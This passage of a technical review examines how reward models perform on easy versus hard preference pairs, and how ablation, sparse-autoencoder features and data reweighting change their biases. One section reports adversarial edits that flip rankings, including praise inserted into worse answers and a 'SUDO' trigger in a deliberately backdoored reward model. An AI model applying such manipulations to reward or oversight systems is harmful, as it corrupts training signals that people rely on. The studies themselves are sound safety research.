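| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scoring head | 91.8% | 76.1% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | General language model | 83.4% | 75.6% | 58.7% |
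| BR-RM-Qwen-14B | Written reasoning | 92.0% | 88.1% | 77.6% |
| F/S-RM-Qwen3-8B, fast | Immediate verdict | 79.4% | 80.1% | 81.5% |
| F/S-RM-Qwen3-8B, slow | Written reasoning | 89.5% | 87.8% | 87.4% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | Language model trained on preferences | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

INF-ORM has the best RewardBench score in the comparison but is less accurate than chance on hard pairs. A researcher who studied that model's internals using only pairs like those in RewardBench would have little reason to suspect how much it relies on style.

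Wu and colleagues' own model has the best overall score, 88.2%, and does almost as well on hard pairs as on easy ones. It takes both answers as input together and can either give a verdict immediately or write out its reasoning first. Reasoning makes it more accurate, but its immediate verdicts show no bias towards elaborate answers either, so reasoning can't be the only reason the gap between easy and hard pairs is so small. The training data may have helped, or the model may benefit from comparing the answers directly instead of scoring each one alone. Models with a scoring head have also improved. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, whose developers used about 20 million annotations, scores 82.6% overall, compared with 70.9% for INF-ORM.

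SOLAR does better on the "hard" pairs than on the "easy" ones, as does a 13-billion-parameter model trained on HH data (69.6% against 53.6%). These models apparently score plainer answers higher. The benchmark's labels describe difficulty for a model that gives higher scores to long, formatted answers, so a "hard" pair can be easy for a model with a different bias. Researchers comparing the mechanisms behind clear and conflict pairs therefore need to check first which style their particular reward model favours.

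### JudgeBench and errors that take work to find

JudgeBench contains 620 pairs of answers to questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o wrote the answers in 350 pairs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote those in the other 270. The questions are difficult and have objectively correct solutions, so many of the pairs are hidden-difference pairs, in which a judge may have to work through the problem to find the mistake.

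More effort should help a model find a hidden difference. Wu and colleagues tested o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, at three levels of reasoning effort. Its accuracy rose from 74.8% at low effort to 81.9% at medium and 86.2% at high, the best score in their comparison. The best model with a scoring head reached 73.4%. On reasoning questions, o3-mini's accuracy rose from 69.4% to 89.8%, but on knowledge questions it rose only from 63.0% to 67.5%, presumably because thinking longer doesn't supply a missing fact.

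Reasoning can also introduce errors. When Wu and colleagues' larger model wrote out its reasoning, it corrected a wrong immediate verdict on 25.7% of JudgeBench cases but replaced a right verdict with a wrong one on 18.1%, a net gain of only about eight points. These reversals suggest that many of its verdicts on these pairs are unstable, even though every pair has a right answer.

Extra effort doesn't help with every kind of hard pair. Yue and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B as a judge on RewardBench 2 when it answered directly, reasoned first, or followed a written guide. Another language model wrote the guide using 100 labelled examples from each section of the benchmark.

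| Qwen3-8B as judge | Mathematics | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 59.0% | 69.6% |
| Reasoning first | 85.1% | 65.6% |
| Following the guide | 71.5% | 93.3% |

Reasoning helped most with mathematics and slightly hurt performance on safety, where the guide helped most. This is probably because the model could already check the mathematics but lacked information about which safety policy the labels followed. Someone with a different view of when a chatbot should refuse might disagree with some of the safety labels. Malik et al. tried to limit this problem by making the safety section conservative where users might disagree about what a model should do.

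### Margins on the pairs that models get wrong

The confidence of Wu and colleagues' model helps predict its errors. The model gave a confident immediate verdict on 5,687 of 14,632 test cases, and 3.8% of these verdicts were wrong, compared with about a quarter of its immediate verdicts on the remaining cases.

For ordinary reward models, the margin between two answers' scores can be a much less reliable sign of which pairs the model gets wrong. Afsharrad and colleagues trained a standard Bradley–Terry model on HelpSteer2 and examined its 433 errors on RewardBench. In these errors, the model scored the wrong answer an average of 3.83 points above the right one, a margin that corresponds to a predicted 98% probability that the wrong answer is better. The largest margins were about 20 points. A set of hard pairs chosen for this model's smallest margins would therefore miss many of its mistakes.

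Their new method reduced the number of errors to 282 and their average size to 0.50 points, with none above 2.5. But training also penalised large cut-off points, which can shrink all of the model's margins, right and wrong, so part of the reduction in size may be a change of scale. A change of scale would not affect the number of errors.

### Tests for pairs without a right answer

All these results concern pairs whose labels the benchmark's builders considered correct. They don't show how a reward model should score the two answers about the father with dementia. To test reward models on contested pairs, researchers would need many votes on each pair and a measure that compares the model's predicted probability for each answer with the share of people who chose it.

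Accuracy is a poor measure for this purpose. If votes split 60–40, a model that always picks the majority's choice matches 60% of the votes, whether its margin is 0.4 or 10. The average Bradley–Terry loss over the votes distinguishes between these margins. On an evenly split pair, it is 0.69 at a margin of 0 and 1.55 at a margin of 3, so unwarranted confidence in either answer raises the loss. Researchers could average this loss over contested pairs and subtract the lowest loss possible for each split.

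Ties need separate treatment so that close pairs aren't confused with contested ones. Reward models with decimal scores rarely produce exact ties. *IdeaReward* (2026), a study of reward models for research ideas, found exact ties in at most about 1% of its own models' comparisons, but often in more than 40–60% of comparisons by language models that gave whole-number ratings. A fair comparison with human ties would therefore have to count margins below some small threshold as ties. Afsharrad and colleagues' method does this and learns the threshold from the data.

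Dropping ties would remove many of the close pairs. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% in Chatbot Arena votes comparing language models, and 21.1% when the two models were nearly equal in quality.

RewardBench 2's section on ties has 102 prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow". To do well, a reward model must score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between the two groups must be larger than the spread among the correct answers. If red scores 4.0, green 3.5 and brown 2.0, the gap is 1.5 and the spread is 0.5, so the model passes. If green scores only 2.5, the gap is 0.5 and the spread is 1.5, so the model fails even though its ranking is right. The top models at publication scored between about 67% and 91% on this section. The section is a good test of close pairs but doesn't cover contested ones, since people don't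 have strong feelings about answers like red and green.

*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) comes closer, because it scores language-model judges against individual people's verdicts. Six people and six model judges compared the same 120 pairs and could call a tie. The researchers excluded one person, who agreed with the others less than they agreed among themselves, and used the other five people's 600 verdicts as the reference. In 63% of the disagreements between people, one called a tie and the other picked a side. When both picked a side, they usually agreed, so most of these pairs seem to be close rather than contested.

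If three people prefer the first answer and two prefer the second, a judge that gives one verdict scores best by picking the first, and the measure gives it no credit for detecting that opinion was divided. Leaving out the person who disagreed most may make sense if that person was careless, but it would also remove a minority view.

Other benchmarks keep close pairs and try to settle the disagreement. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on long research reports and includes only pairs whose quality scores differ by at most 10 points out of 100. Annotators initially agreed on 63% of these pairs and, after discussion, on about 85%. Discussion can expose an error that one annotator missed, but the final label doesn't record whether someone had a good reason to disagree at first. Zhang and colleagues found that margins didn't identify divided pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2,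 and their tests are more relevant to contested pairs than the standard accuracy scores.

### What models learn from easy and hard pairs

Training experiments can also test whether hard pairs are mostly noise. A model should learn little from noise, so if it does learn from hard pairs, they must contain some signal, although it might not be the signal in the preference label.

In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues tried to isolate difficulty from other differences between datasets. They assumed access to an "oracle", a reward model whose scores they could treat as the truth, and measured a pair's difficulty by the gap between the oracle's scores for the two answers. They then trained reward models, as well as language models using GRPO and direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the language model itself, without a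 separate reward model. It scores an answer by how much more likely training has made it than it was under the starting model.

In all three kinds of training, pairs with larger gaps led to better results than pairs with smaller ones, particularly for smaller models. The advantage remained when the gap estimates were noisy. Training on only the easiest 20% of pairs often matched or beat training on the full dataset.

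These results support choosing easy pairs when the aim is to train cheaply. They don't necessarily mean that hard pairs are noise. Even with a perfect label, a pair whose two answers hardly differ may have little to teach. In the simplest reward model, with one feature and a weight of 1, the margin equals the difference $x$ between the answers on that feature. A single vote then carries information about the weight equal to

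$$x^2\,p(1-p), \qquad p = \sigma(x).$$

The information a pair gives about a shared weight is about 0.01 at a difference of 0.2, 0.42 at a difference of 2 and 0.09 at a difference of 6. A close vote is best for measuring one pair's margin, but a fairly clear pair is better for learning a weight that applies to every pair. Pairs that are too obvious are less useful for learning that weight.

Conflict pairs are an exception. If there is a second feature with the same weight, and one answer is ahead by 2 on correctness and behind by 2 on style, the margin is 0. But when one weight is known, a vote on this pair has an information value of 1.0 about the other, about 100 times as much as in the pair with a difference of 0.2. A dataset's small-margin pairs can therefore include both its least and its most informative ones. An experiment that groups pairs by margin averages over both kinds, so its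 result depends on how common each kind is.

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that hard pairs become useful with a different training method. They measured difficulty by the gap between the ratings that language models had given the two answers in UltraFeedback. About half of the pairs had a gap below one point. They divided the dataset into three levels of difficulty and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each level, and the results got worse as the pairs got harder.

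One possible reason is a side effect called likelihood displacement. DPO trains a model to increase the difference between the two answers' scores, which can make both answers less likely as long as the rejected one falls further. When the answers are similar, making the rejected one less likely can easily make the preferred one less likely too. This would be a problem with DPO and wouldn't show that the preference labels were wrong. It also doesn't necessarily affect a reward model, which doesn't have to write the answers.

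Pang and colleagues therefore used DPO for the easier pairs and ordinary fine-tuning for the 7,387 hardest, which trains the language model to imitate the preferred answer and ignores the rejected one. On AlpacaEval 2, where another language model judges the answers, the length-corrected win rate rose from 9.4% with DPO alone to 14.4%. But on Arena-Hard, a similar test, the win rate fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. Using ordinary fine-tuning for a larger share of the dataset removed the gain on AlpacaEval 2.

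This is evidence that the hard pairs contain good answers, but weaker evidence that their preference labels are useful, because imitation doesn't use the comparison. If two answers are almost equally good, imitating the rejected one might work nearly as well. Training one copy of the model on the preferred answers and another on the rejected answers would show whether the labels matter.

### Why earlier findings conflict

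Other studies define difficulty in several ways and train different kinds of model, so their results can differ without contradicting one another. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, found that filtering training data for large, consistent differences in reward improved reward models. *Less is More* (2025) also favours large margins, and combines margins from several sources to reduce noise in DPO.

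*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion, using a language model trained with DPO to estimate the gap. Reward models trained on only the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps beat those trained on the full dataset in more than 67% of comparisons. A small gap here may mean that the language model hasn't yet learned to separate the answers, even if they differ greatly in quality. Under Wibisono and colleagues' oracle, such a pair would have a large gap and count as easy.

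*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) measures a pair's difficulty by validation loss, which is how badly a model trained on other data predicts the label. Removing the pairs with the highest loss improved DPO across four language models and two datasets. Ordering the remaining pairs by difficulty added little. But validation loss is high whenever a competent model disagrees with the label, so it picks out mislabelled pairs along with difficult ones. Consistent with this, the high-loss pairs did more harm in a version of UltraFeedback known to contain bad labels. The paper also reports that a model's capacity determines how difficult a pair it can learn from, so the same pair may help a large model and hurt a small one.

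Prompts can also be difficult. *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) calls a prompt difficult if a language model's answers to it have a low average reward. Training on the hardest quarter of prompts gave worse results than training on an equal number of easier ones, and adding the hardest quarter to the easier prompts did not improve the results. A low average reward is weak evidence about whether the two answers in a pair are close, since one bad answer can be much worse than another.

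| Study | Model trained | What counts as hard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wibisono and colleagues | Reward models and language models | Small gap in an oracle's scores | Easier pairs work better |
| Lin and colleagues | Reward models, then language models | Small or inconsistent reward difference | Easier pairs work better |
| *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* | Reward models and language models | Small gap for a DPO-trained model | Hardest 10% often beats full data |
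| Pang and colleagues | Language models | Small gap in AI ratings | Harmful with DPO; mixed gains with imitation |
| *Less is More* | Language models | Small combined margin | Favours easier pairs |
| *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* | Language models | High validation loss | Removing hard pairs helps |
| *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization* | Language models | Low average reward for a prompt | Hardest quarter does not help |

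*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* argues that the value of a pair also depends on what the model has already learned. In *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) take this into account when training a generative reward model. They first train it on 50,000 pairs, then have it judge each remaining pair eight times and keep those it gets right two to six times. A practical reason is that, if the reward depends only on correctness, a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a pair it always gets right or always gets wrong, because all the rewards in the group are equal. The selection favours pairs that this model judges inconsistently and leaves out those it gets wrong every time.

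The choice of test may matter as much as the choice of training pairs. The study that favoured small DPO gaps tested its reward models on RewardBench, which has many clear pairs and isn't very sensitive to bad training data. When Afsharrad and colleagues replaced a quarter of their training labels with random ones, their new method did as well on RewardBench as it had with clean labels. A reward model trained on a small selection of pairs could match one trained on the full dataset on that benchmark and still score the better-formatted wrong answer above the correct one on RM-Bench's hard pairs.

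## Interventions inside reward models on easy and hard pairs

When a reward model scores a well-formatted wrong answer above a plain correct one, it may be using the same parts of its network that rank easy pairs correctly. Researchers can test this by changing the network and measuring accuracy on easy and hard pairs. In the most direct test so far, *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) switched off a tenth of the neurons in 54 small reward models.

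### Switching off the most active neurons

Tanwar and Atanasova trained reward models from six language models, three versions of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each one on the helpfulness pairs in the HH data, on the harmlessness pairs, and on both together, using three random seeds for each combination. The best reward model ranked about 75% of validation pairs correctly.

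A neuron here is one of the numbers a layer computes at each word position. Tanwar and Atanasova ranked the neurons by their average activity on data like the model's training data, set the top 10% to zero, and tested the model on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. The table gives average accuracy before and after this change.

| Test set | Chance | Trained on helpfulness | Trained on harmlessness |
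|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval Easy | 50% | 87.4% → 69.0% | 17.8% → 35.4% |
| AlpacaEval Length | 50% | 79.1% → 54.9% | 37.5% → 43.9% |
| LLMBar GPTInst (adversarial) | 50% | 22.8% → 34.7% | 64.7% → 57.2% |
| LLMBar Neighbor (adversarial) | 50% | 23.5% → 31.1% | 74.3% → 62.3% |
| LLMBar Manual (adversarial) | 50% | 20.7% → 31.4% | 65.5% → 56.8% |
| RewardBench 2, focus | 25% | 20.6% → 19.2% | 37.3% → 32.8% |
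| RewardBench 2, factuality | 25% | 27.7% → 21.9% | 32.5% → 27.8% |

The helpfulness-trained models lost 18 points on AlpacaEval Easy, where a strong model's answers are paired with a much weaker model's. They gained 6 to 12 points on the adversarial LLMBar sets, where the wrong answer looks good but doesn't do what the user asked. The harmlessness-trained models, which began with the opposite strengths, gained on AlpacaEval Easy and lost on the LLMBar sets.

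The two benchmarks have different chance levels, so their percentages can't be compared directly. A score of 22.8% on an LLMBar set means that the model usually prefers the wrong answer, but 20.6% on the focus section is only a little worse than guessing. Tanwar and Atanasova also report averages over both kinds of test, such as a 7-point drop for the helpfulness-trained models, and those averages have no single chance level.

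XSTest, a set of safety prompts, shows most clearly what the models were doing. Some of its prompts should be refused, and others only sound alarming. The harmlessness-trained models were right on 98.7% of the first group and 5.8% of the second, so they strongly preferred the refusal in both groups, about 96% of the time overall. After the ablation, they preferred it in 71% of the first group and 67% of the second. A general preference for refusals explains both their success on the first group and their failure on the second, and the ablation weakened that preference about equally in both.

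### Misleading neurons or general damage

The LLMBar results might mean that the same neurons cause success on easy pairs and failure on adversarial ones. For example, some neurons could respond to answers that look thorough and cooperative, which is usually the better answer in AlpacaEval but the worse one in LLMBar. A researcher using only easy pairs could then find these neurons, but would see only that they help.

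The ablation may instead have damaged the network so badly that its choices became partly random. Random choices between two answers pull accuracy towards 50%, which would lower an accuracy of 87% and raise one of 23%. The evidence for this is fairly strong, since 49 of the 51 RewardBench averages moved towards 50%. These averages cover the study's 17 two-answer sets under each of the three kinds of training.

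After the ablation, some of the models were also close to chance on the kind of pair they had been trained on. SmolLM2-1.7B, trained on helpfulness, ranked 74.5% of validation pairs correctly before the ablation and 50.4% of HH pairs after it. GPT-2 medium went from 71.3% to 50.9%, while its accuracy on LLMBar GPTInst rose from 21.7% to 47.1%. The ablation seems to have removed most of the model's preferences rather than repaired them.

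Tanwar and Atanasova found that scores clustered more closely around zero after the ablation, but a change of scale alone wouldn't affect accuracy.

General damage doesn't explain every result, though. Before the ablation, the helpfulness-trained models scored about 29 points above chance on AlpacaEval Length and about 29 points below it on LLMBar Manual, an adversarial set. The ablation removed 83% of the first gap but only 37% of the second. Random damage should have shrunk both gaps about equally, unless the models' margins were larger on the adversarial pairs. Removing neurons that mostly carried a misleading cue should have had more effect on the adversarial set, and might have raised accuracy there above 50%. The selected neurons probably carry useful signals as well as misleading ones.

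The largest model, SmolLM2-1.7B, is another exception. Its accuracy on LLMBar GPTInst fell from 31.9% to 24.6%, further below chance. That set has only 92 pairs, but the result is a reason not to expect the average pattern in larger models.

A comparison with random neurons could separate the two explanations. Tanwar and Atanasova ran one on HH test pairs to check that the most active neurons matter more than others, so it doesn't show whether random damage also raises accuracy on LLMBar. Removing the same number of random neurons wouldn't be enough, because it does less harm. A fair control would switch off random neurons, starting with the same number in each layer and adding more if necessary, until accuracy on AlpacaEval Easy also fell to 69%. If accuracy on LLMBar GPTInst then rose to about 35%, general damage would be enough to explain the gain. If it stayed near 23%, the selected neurons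 would have a specific role in the errors.

Researchers could also compare the verdicts on each pair before and after the ablation, without running a new one. Suppose a model ranks 23 of 100 adversarial pairs correctly before the ablation and 35 after it. If the ablation replaced 44% of the verdicts with coin flips, about 17 wrong verdicts would become right and 5 right ones would become wrong. If it only removed a misleading cue, about 12 wrong verdicts would become right and almost no right ones would become wrong.

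Setting the neurons' activity to zero may have added to the damage, since a neuron with high average activity is rarely near zero. Tanwar and Atanasova tried replacing each neuron's activity with its average instead, but the results varied much more between models, so they used zeros throughout.

### Neurons shared by helpfulness and harmlessness

The same study compared the lists of most active neurons in the helpfulness-trained and harmlessness-trained models. The overlap, meaning the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one, was about 50%. Random lists with the same number of neurons in each layer overlapped by 30%. This baseline is high because the selected neurons are concentrated in the late layers.

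The size of the shared group is uncertain. Two lists that each contain 10% of the network and overlap by 50% have 6.7% of all neurons in common, but Tanwar and Atanasova report that under 5% are shared. If that figure is right, the overlap is at most 33%, barely more than the overlap between the random lists.

In the models trained on both kinds of data, switching off the shared neurons lowered average accuracy by 10.0 points on the harmlessness tests and 4.4 on the helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons found on only one list never lowered accuracy by more than 1.2 points. Switching off the shared neurons also reproduced the earlier pattern almost completely, lowering accuracy on AlpacaEval Easy from 88.6% to 70.0% and raising it on LLMBar GPTInst from 22.8% to 34.0%.

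Neurons that are very active on both kinds of data may be needed for any answer, which would again favour damage as the explanation. To find out what these shared neurons represent, Tanwar and Atanasova copied their activity from the two single-purpose models into the mixed one. They scored a test +1 if both copies moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if in opposite directions. On the harmlessness tests, the shared neurons averaged −0.50, compared with 0.38 for random neurons. On the helpfulness tests, they averaged −0.04, compared with 0.09.

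They conclude that helpfulness and harmlessness training give the same neurons incompatible roles. The harmlessness results support this, but they come from only eight tests. The helpfulness results are too close to zero to show much, and the two sources agreed about as often as they disagreed on the adversarial LLMBar sets.

### Formatting features and a better control

The two responses in each of RM-Bench's normal pairs are matched in style, so these pairs provide a control that the LLMBar comparison lacks. Removing a preference for style should not change accuracy on them, while general damage to the model should lower it.

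Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this benchmark in *SteerRM* to test features from sparse autoencoders. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain text. They looked for features that were reliably more active on the Markdown version, chose the top ten and switched them off whenever the reward model scored an answer. Most of the candidates were in the first few layers, and one responds to the asterisks that mark bold text.

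For comparison, Sun and colleagues tried a cruder method. They took the average difference in internal activity between the formatted and plain versions and subtracted it from the activity on every answer. The table shows the results of both methods on two of their six main reward models.

| Reward model | Intervention | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | None | 88.9% | 74.9% | 47.3% |
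| Skywork | Ten features off | 83.9% | 74.1% | 56.5% |
| Skywork | Average difference subtracted | 20.8% | 54.0% | 81.5% |
| QRM | None | 87.8% | 73.4% | 47.5% |
| QRM | Ten features off | 81.1% | 71.2% | 54.9% |
| QRM | Average difference subtracted | 46.8% | 46.4% | 49.6% |

The crude method damaged QRM generally, leaving all three of its results near 50%. It raised Skywork's accuracy on hard pairs to 81.5%, which would look like a great success on its own, but lowered its accuracy on normal pairs to 54.0%. Skywork was therefore giving plainer answers higher scores almost regardless of content.

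The subtraction takes the same amount away from both answers, so it wouldn't change their ranking if the later layers only added up their inputs. The large changes suggest that these layers respond to combinations of signals, at least when an intervention pushes them this far from normal.

Switching off the ten features worked much better. Across the six models, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on hard pairs and fell by 5.1 on easy pairs and 1.0 on normal pairs. General damage to a model can't easily produce that result, particularly in Skywork, where accuracy on hard pairs went from below 50% to well above it. The features therefore raise accuracy on easy pairs and lower it on hard ones, a pattern the LLMBar results suggested but couldn't establish.

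Sun and colleagues found these features using pairs of answers that differed only in formatting, not hard pairs or ordinary preference pairs. The method worked because they already suspected formatting. Much of the problem remained after the repair, with the Skywork model's accuracy still 27 percentage points higher on easy pairs than on hard ones.

The side effects depend on the reward model. When Sun and colleagues took the features chosen for Skywork and switched them off in another model, Tulu, accuracy on hard pairs rose from 33.9% to 62.3%. But accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on easy pairs and from 73.8% to 63.4% on normal pairs, so the change removed useful information along with the bias.

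### Reweighting the training pairs

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, looked for the source of the bias in the training data. They trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 preference pairs and estimated how giving each pair more weight would change the model's loss on RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard pairs. They call this effect a susceptibility. For a training pair $z$ and an RM-Bench split with average loss $\phi$, it is

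$$\chi_z(\phi) = -\operatorname{Cov}[\phi,\ \ell_z - L],$$

where $\ell_z$ is the loss on that pair and $L$ is the average loss on the training data. The covariance runs over many slightly altered copies of the trained network. If the copies that do unusually well on a training pair also do well on the hard split, the susceptibility is negative, and more weight on that pair should lower the loss on the hard split.

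Wang and colleagues then solved for training-pair weights that should raise the loss on easy pairs and lower it on normal and hard ones. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs they swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They retrained the model from scratch with the new weights and repeated the comparison with five seeds. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on hard pairs and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on easy ones. It fell by only 1.5 points on normal pairs and 1.4 points on RewardBench 2.

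The overall figures conceal large differences between subjects.

| Subject | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% → 65.5% | 73.2% → 74.3% | 29.9% → 65.9% |
| Code | 73.0% → 73.2% | 52.2% → 52.9% | 29.1% → 29.4% |
| Mathematics | 88.7% → 77.3% | 60.6% → 58.4% | 21.4% → 35.2% |
| Safety, should refuse | 99.1% → 92.8% | 98.6% → 99.4% | 96.9% → 99.8% |
| Safety, should answer | 96.3% → 52.2% | 92.2% → 75.4% | 74.9% → 89.1% |

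In chat, the gap between easy and hard pairs disappeared and the model judged content as well as before. In code, nothing changed. The original model was right on only 52.2% of code pairs with matched style, so it could barely tell working code from broken code. Without its preference for style, it would have had little basis for choosing between them. Failures on hard pairs can therefore have different causes, and removing a misleading cue helps only if the model has a better one.

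The worst side effect was on harmless prompts that sound alarming, where accuracy on easy pairs fell by 44 points. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the preferred one was more than twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, presumably because they also train a model to favor long answers. When they reset those weights to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank to 13 points and the gain on hard pairs remained. A more detailed target, with separate goals for each subject, almost eliminated the side effect, but it raised accuracy on hard pairs by only 10.2 points and lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3.

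In the Magpie Ultra training pairs, a model trained to follow instructions wrote the preferred answer and a base model without that training wrote the rejected one, so many of these pairs are probably clear-cut. Wang and colleagues estimated that they mostly help on RM-Bench, but help more on its easy pairs than on its normal or hard ones. The new weights therefore gave them less importance. The weights gave more importance to pairs from OffsetBias, a dataset designed to counteract biases like these.

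This experiment doesn't show that someone with only ordinary pairs could have found the same repair. Wang and colleagues used the losses on RM-Bench's hard pairs to choose the weights, then tested the model on the same benchmark. They also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings. The drop in performance on easy pairs was partly deliberate, since they had aimed for a higher loss on those pairs.

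### Preferences that flip after a small edit

Some hard pairs are clear to people but unstable for the reward model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes experiments that began with pairs four reward models ranked correctly and then changed the text until the ranking reversed. The researchers did this in three ways:

- They had GPT-4o reword the answers at the words that most affected the score.
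- They added a warning to the better answer and a sentence praising the worse one as helpful and safe.
- They put the word "SUDO" in the prompt, which reverses the preferences of a reward model that its makers had deliberately poisoned during training.

The edits are supposed to leave the right choice unchanged. This is doubtful for the second kind, because a reader might reasonably mark down a correct answer that ends by warning that it may be harmful or misleading.

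The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the reward models' internal activity and looked for features that became more active after the edits. In one repair, they suppressed those features. In another, they learned a weight for every feature and added the weighted sum to the reward model's score. The table gives results for pairs from the HH data.

| Reward model and edit | Repair | Original pairs | Edited pairs | RewardBench 2 |
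|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B, rewording | Suppress features | 85.8% | 29.5% | 87.0% → 81.4% |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B, rewording | Learned correction | 93.8% | 20.5% | 87.0% → 87.1% |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B, added sentences | Learned correction | 96.1% | 81.3% | 87.0% → 86.4% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 4B, rewording | Suppress features | 76.8% | 44.0% | 83.0% → 59.6% |
| Poisoned 7B, trigger word | Suppress features | 95.6% | 95.1% | 41.8% → 41.3% |

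Before any repair, accuracy was 100% on the original pairs and 0% on the edited ones, because the researchers kept only pairs whose ranking had reversed. Any disturbance can therefore look like a repair. If damage replaced half of the model's verdicts with coin flips, accuracy would be 75% on the original pairs and 25% on the edited ones. The two figures always add up to 100% under this kind of damage, so a total well above 100% is a sign of real repair.

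The trigger word passes this check easily, with a total of 191, and so does the learned correction for added sentences, with 177. The totals for rewording are much less convincing, at 114 to 121. GPT-4o reworded the answers only until the ranking reversed, so many of the edited pairs may have margins just below zero. A small disturbance could reverse them again without affecting the original pairs as much. The Qwen model also lost 23 points on RewardBench 2 when the researchers suppressed its features.

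The researchers found these features by comparing original and edited pairs, which required examples of the failure. The results show that a few features can account for some failures, especially ones with an obvious trigger, but not that studying the original pairs alone would have identified those features.

### Length, hedging and agreement with the user

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) sorted the failures of five reward models by how easy they were to remove. For each bias, they wrote answers that differed in one feature, such as whether the answer begins "I'm not entirely sure". They averaged the network's final internal state over the answers with that feature and over the answers without it, then scaled the difference between the two averages to length 1 to get the bias direction, $p$. They then removed that direction from every answer's internal state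 $h$.

With a linear scoring head $w$, the effect on the score is simple:

$$r_{\text{new}} = r - (p \cdot h)(w \cdot p).$$

The first factor measures how strongly the answer shows the cue, and the second measures how much the scoring head raises the score for it. The method therefore subtracts the same number of points for each unit of the cue, whatever else the answer contains. It should work well when the effects of different cues simply add together, and poorly when the effect of one cue depends on another.

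Fein and colleagues studied length using school mathematics questions. They found the length direction by comparing short correct answers with long correct ones, then tested it on pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer. An older reward model scored long answers too highly, but several recent models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a longer correct one. Removing the direction narrowed the gap in both cases. As with formatting, the researchers isolated the cue while holding correctness fixed and could then use it to repair errors on conflict pairs.

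Hedging was a larger problem, lowering the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. Removing the direction for hedging reduced this drop in all five models. The models still preferred the direct version of an answer when they could identify the correct one, which suggests that the removal left their judgement of correctness largely intact.

Removing bias directions lowered accuracy on general tests only slightly, if at all. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1% after removing the hedging direction and fell to 69.3% after removing length, answer position or all three biases together. Removing a bias could also bring little benefit. When a reward model picked the best of 64 answers to each mathematics question, removing the length direction cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.076 to 0.007, but accuracy rose only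 from 62.1% to 62.8%.

The same change can also help one model and harm another. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models preferred statements of high confidence when the answer was correct and statements of low confidence when it was wrong. Removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model and lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. In the second model, those directions apparently carried useful information about whether the answer was right.

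Agreement with the user was harder to repair. Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models preferred the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a direction for agreement couldn't reduce this preference without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other problems.

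That is surprising if agreement only adds points to whichever answer the user suggests. The model ranked the correct answer first without a suggestion, so removing the extra points should restore that ranking whether the user was right or wrong. Either the direction for agreement also carries information about correctness, as Fein and colleagues suggest, or the network combines the two in a way that no single direction captures. In both cases, studying only pairs in which the user was right would give a researcher a poor idea of what happens when the user is wrong.

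Fein and colleagues classify length, hedging and position as low-complexity biases. They classify agreement and a preference for the writing style of particular language models as high-complexity biases. These labels are useful for deciding what to repair first, but they mostly reflect whether the simple method worked and don't explain how the network produces the biases that remain.

### Do rare cases have their own circuits?

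These experiments mostly involve signals that help on some pairs and mislead on others. *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (Liu, 2025) proposes instead that reward models develop separate circuits for rare kinds of comparison. These circuits would be trained on few examples, so their scores would be unreliable, and a language model trained against the reward model could learn to exploit them. If this is right, experiments on common, clear pairs would miss these circuits altogether.

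Liu defines a circuit as specialised if its average activity is higher on rare inputs than on common ones by more than a chosen amount. The proposal includes an upper limit on the error for rare inputs. This limit rises with the number of specialised circuits and with how differently they behave from the others, and falls as the number of rare training examples grows. Liu does not derive the limit. It also assumes that specialised circuits exist, so it can't be evidence that they do.

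The paper has no experiments on reward models. Its evidence comes from earlier work by Liu and colleagues, who found neurons in language models that respond specifically to rare words. That makes the idea plausible, since most reward models start out as language models. But a rare word is very different from a rare kind of preference, and many hard pairs aren't rare. For example, wrong answers with neat headings are fairly common, and the formatting features that Sun and colleagues found are active on both easy and hard pairs.

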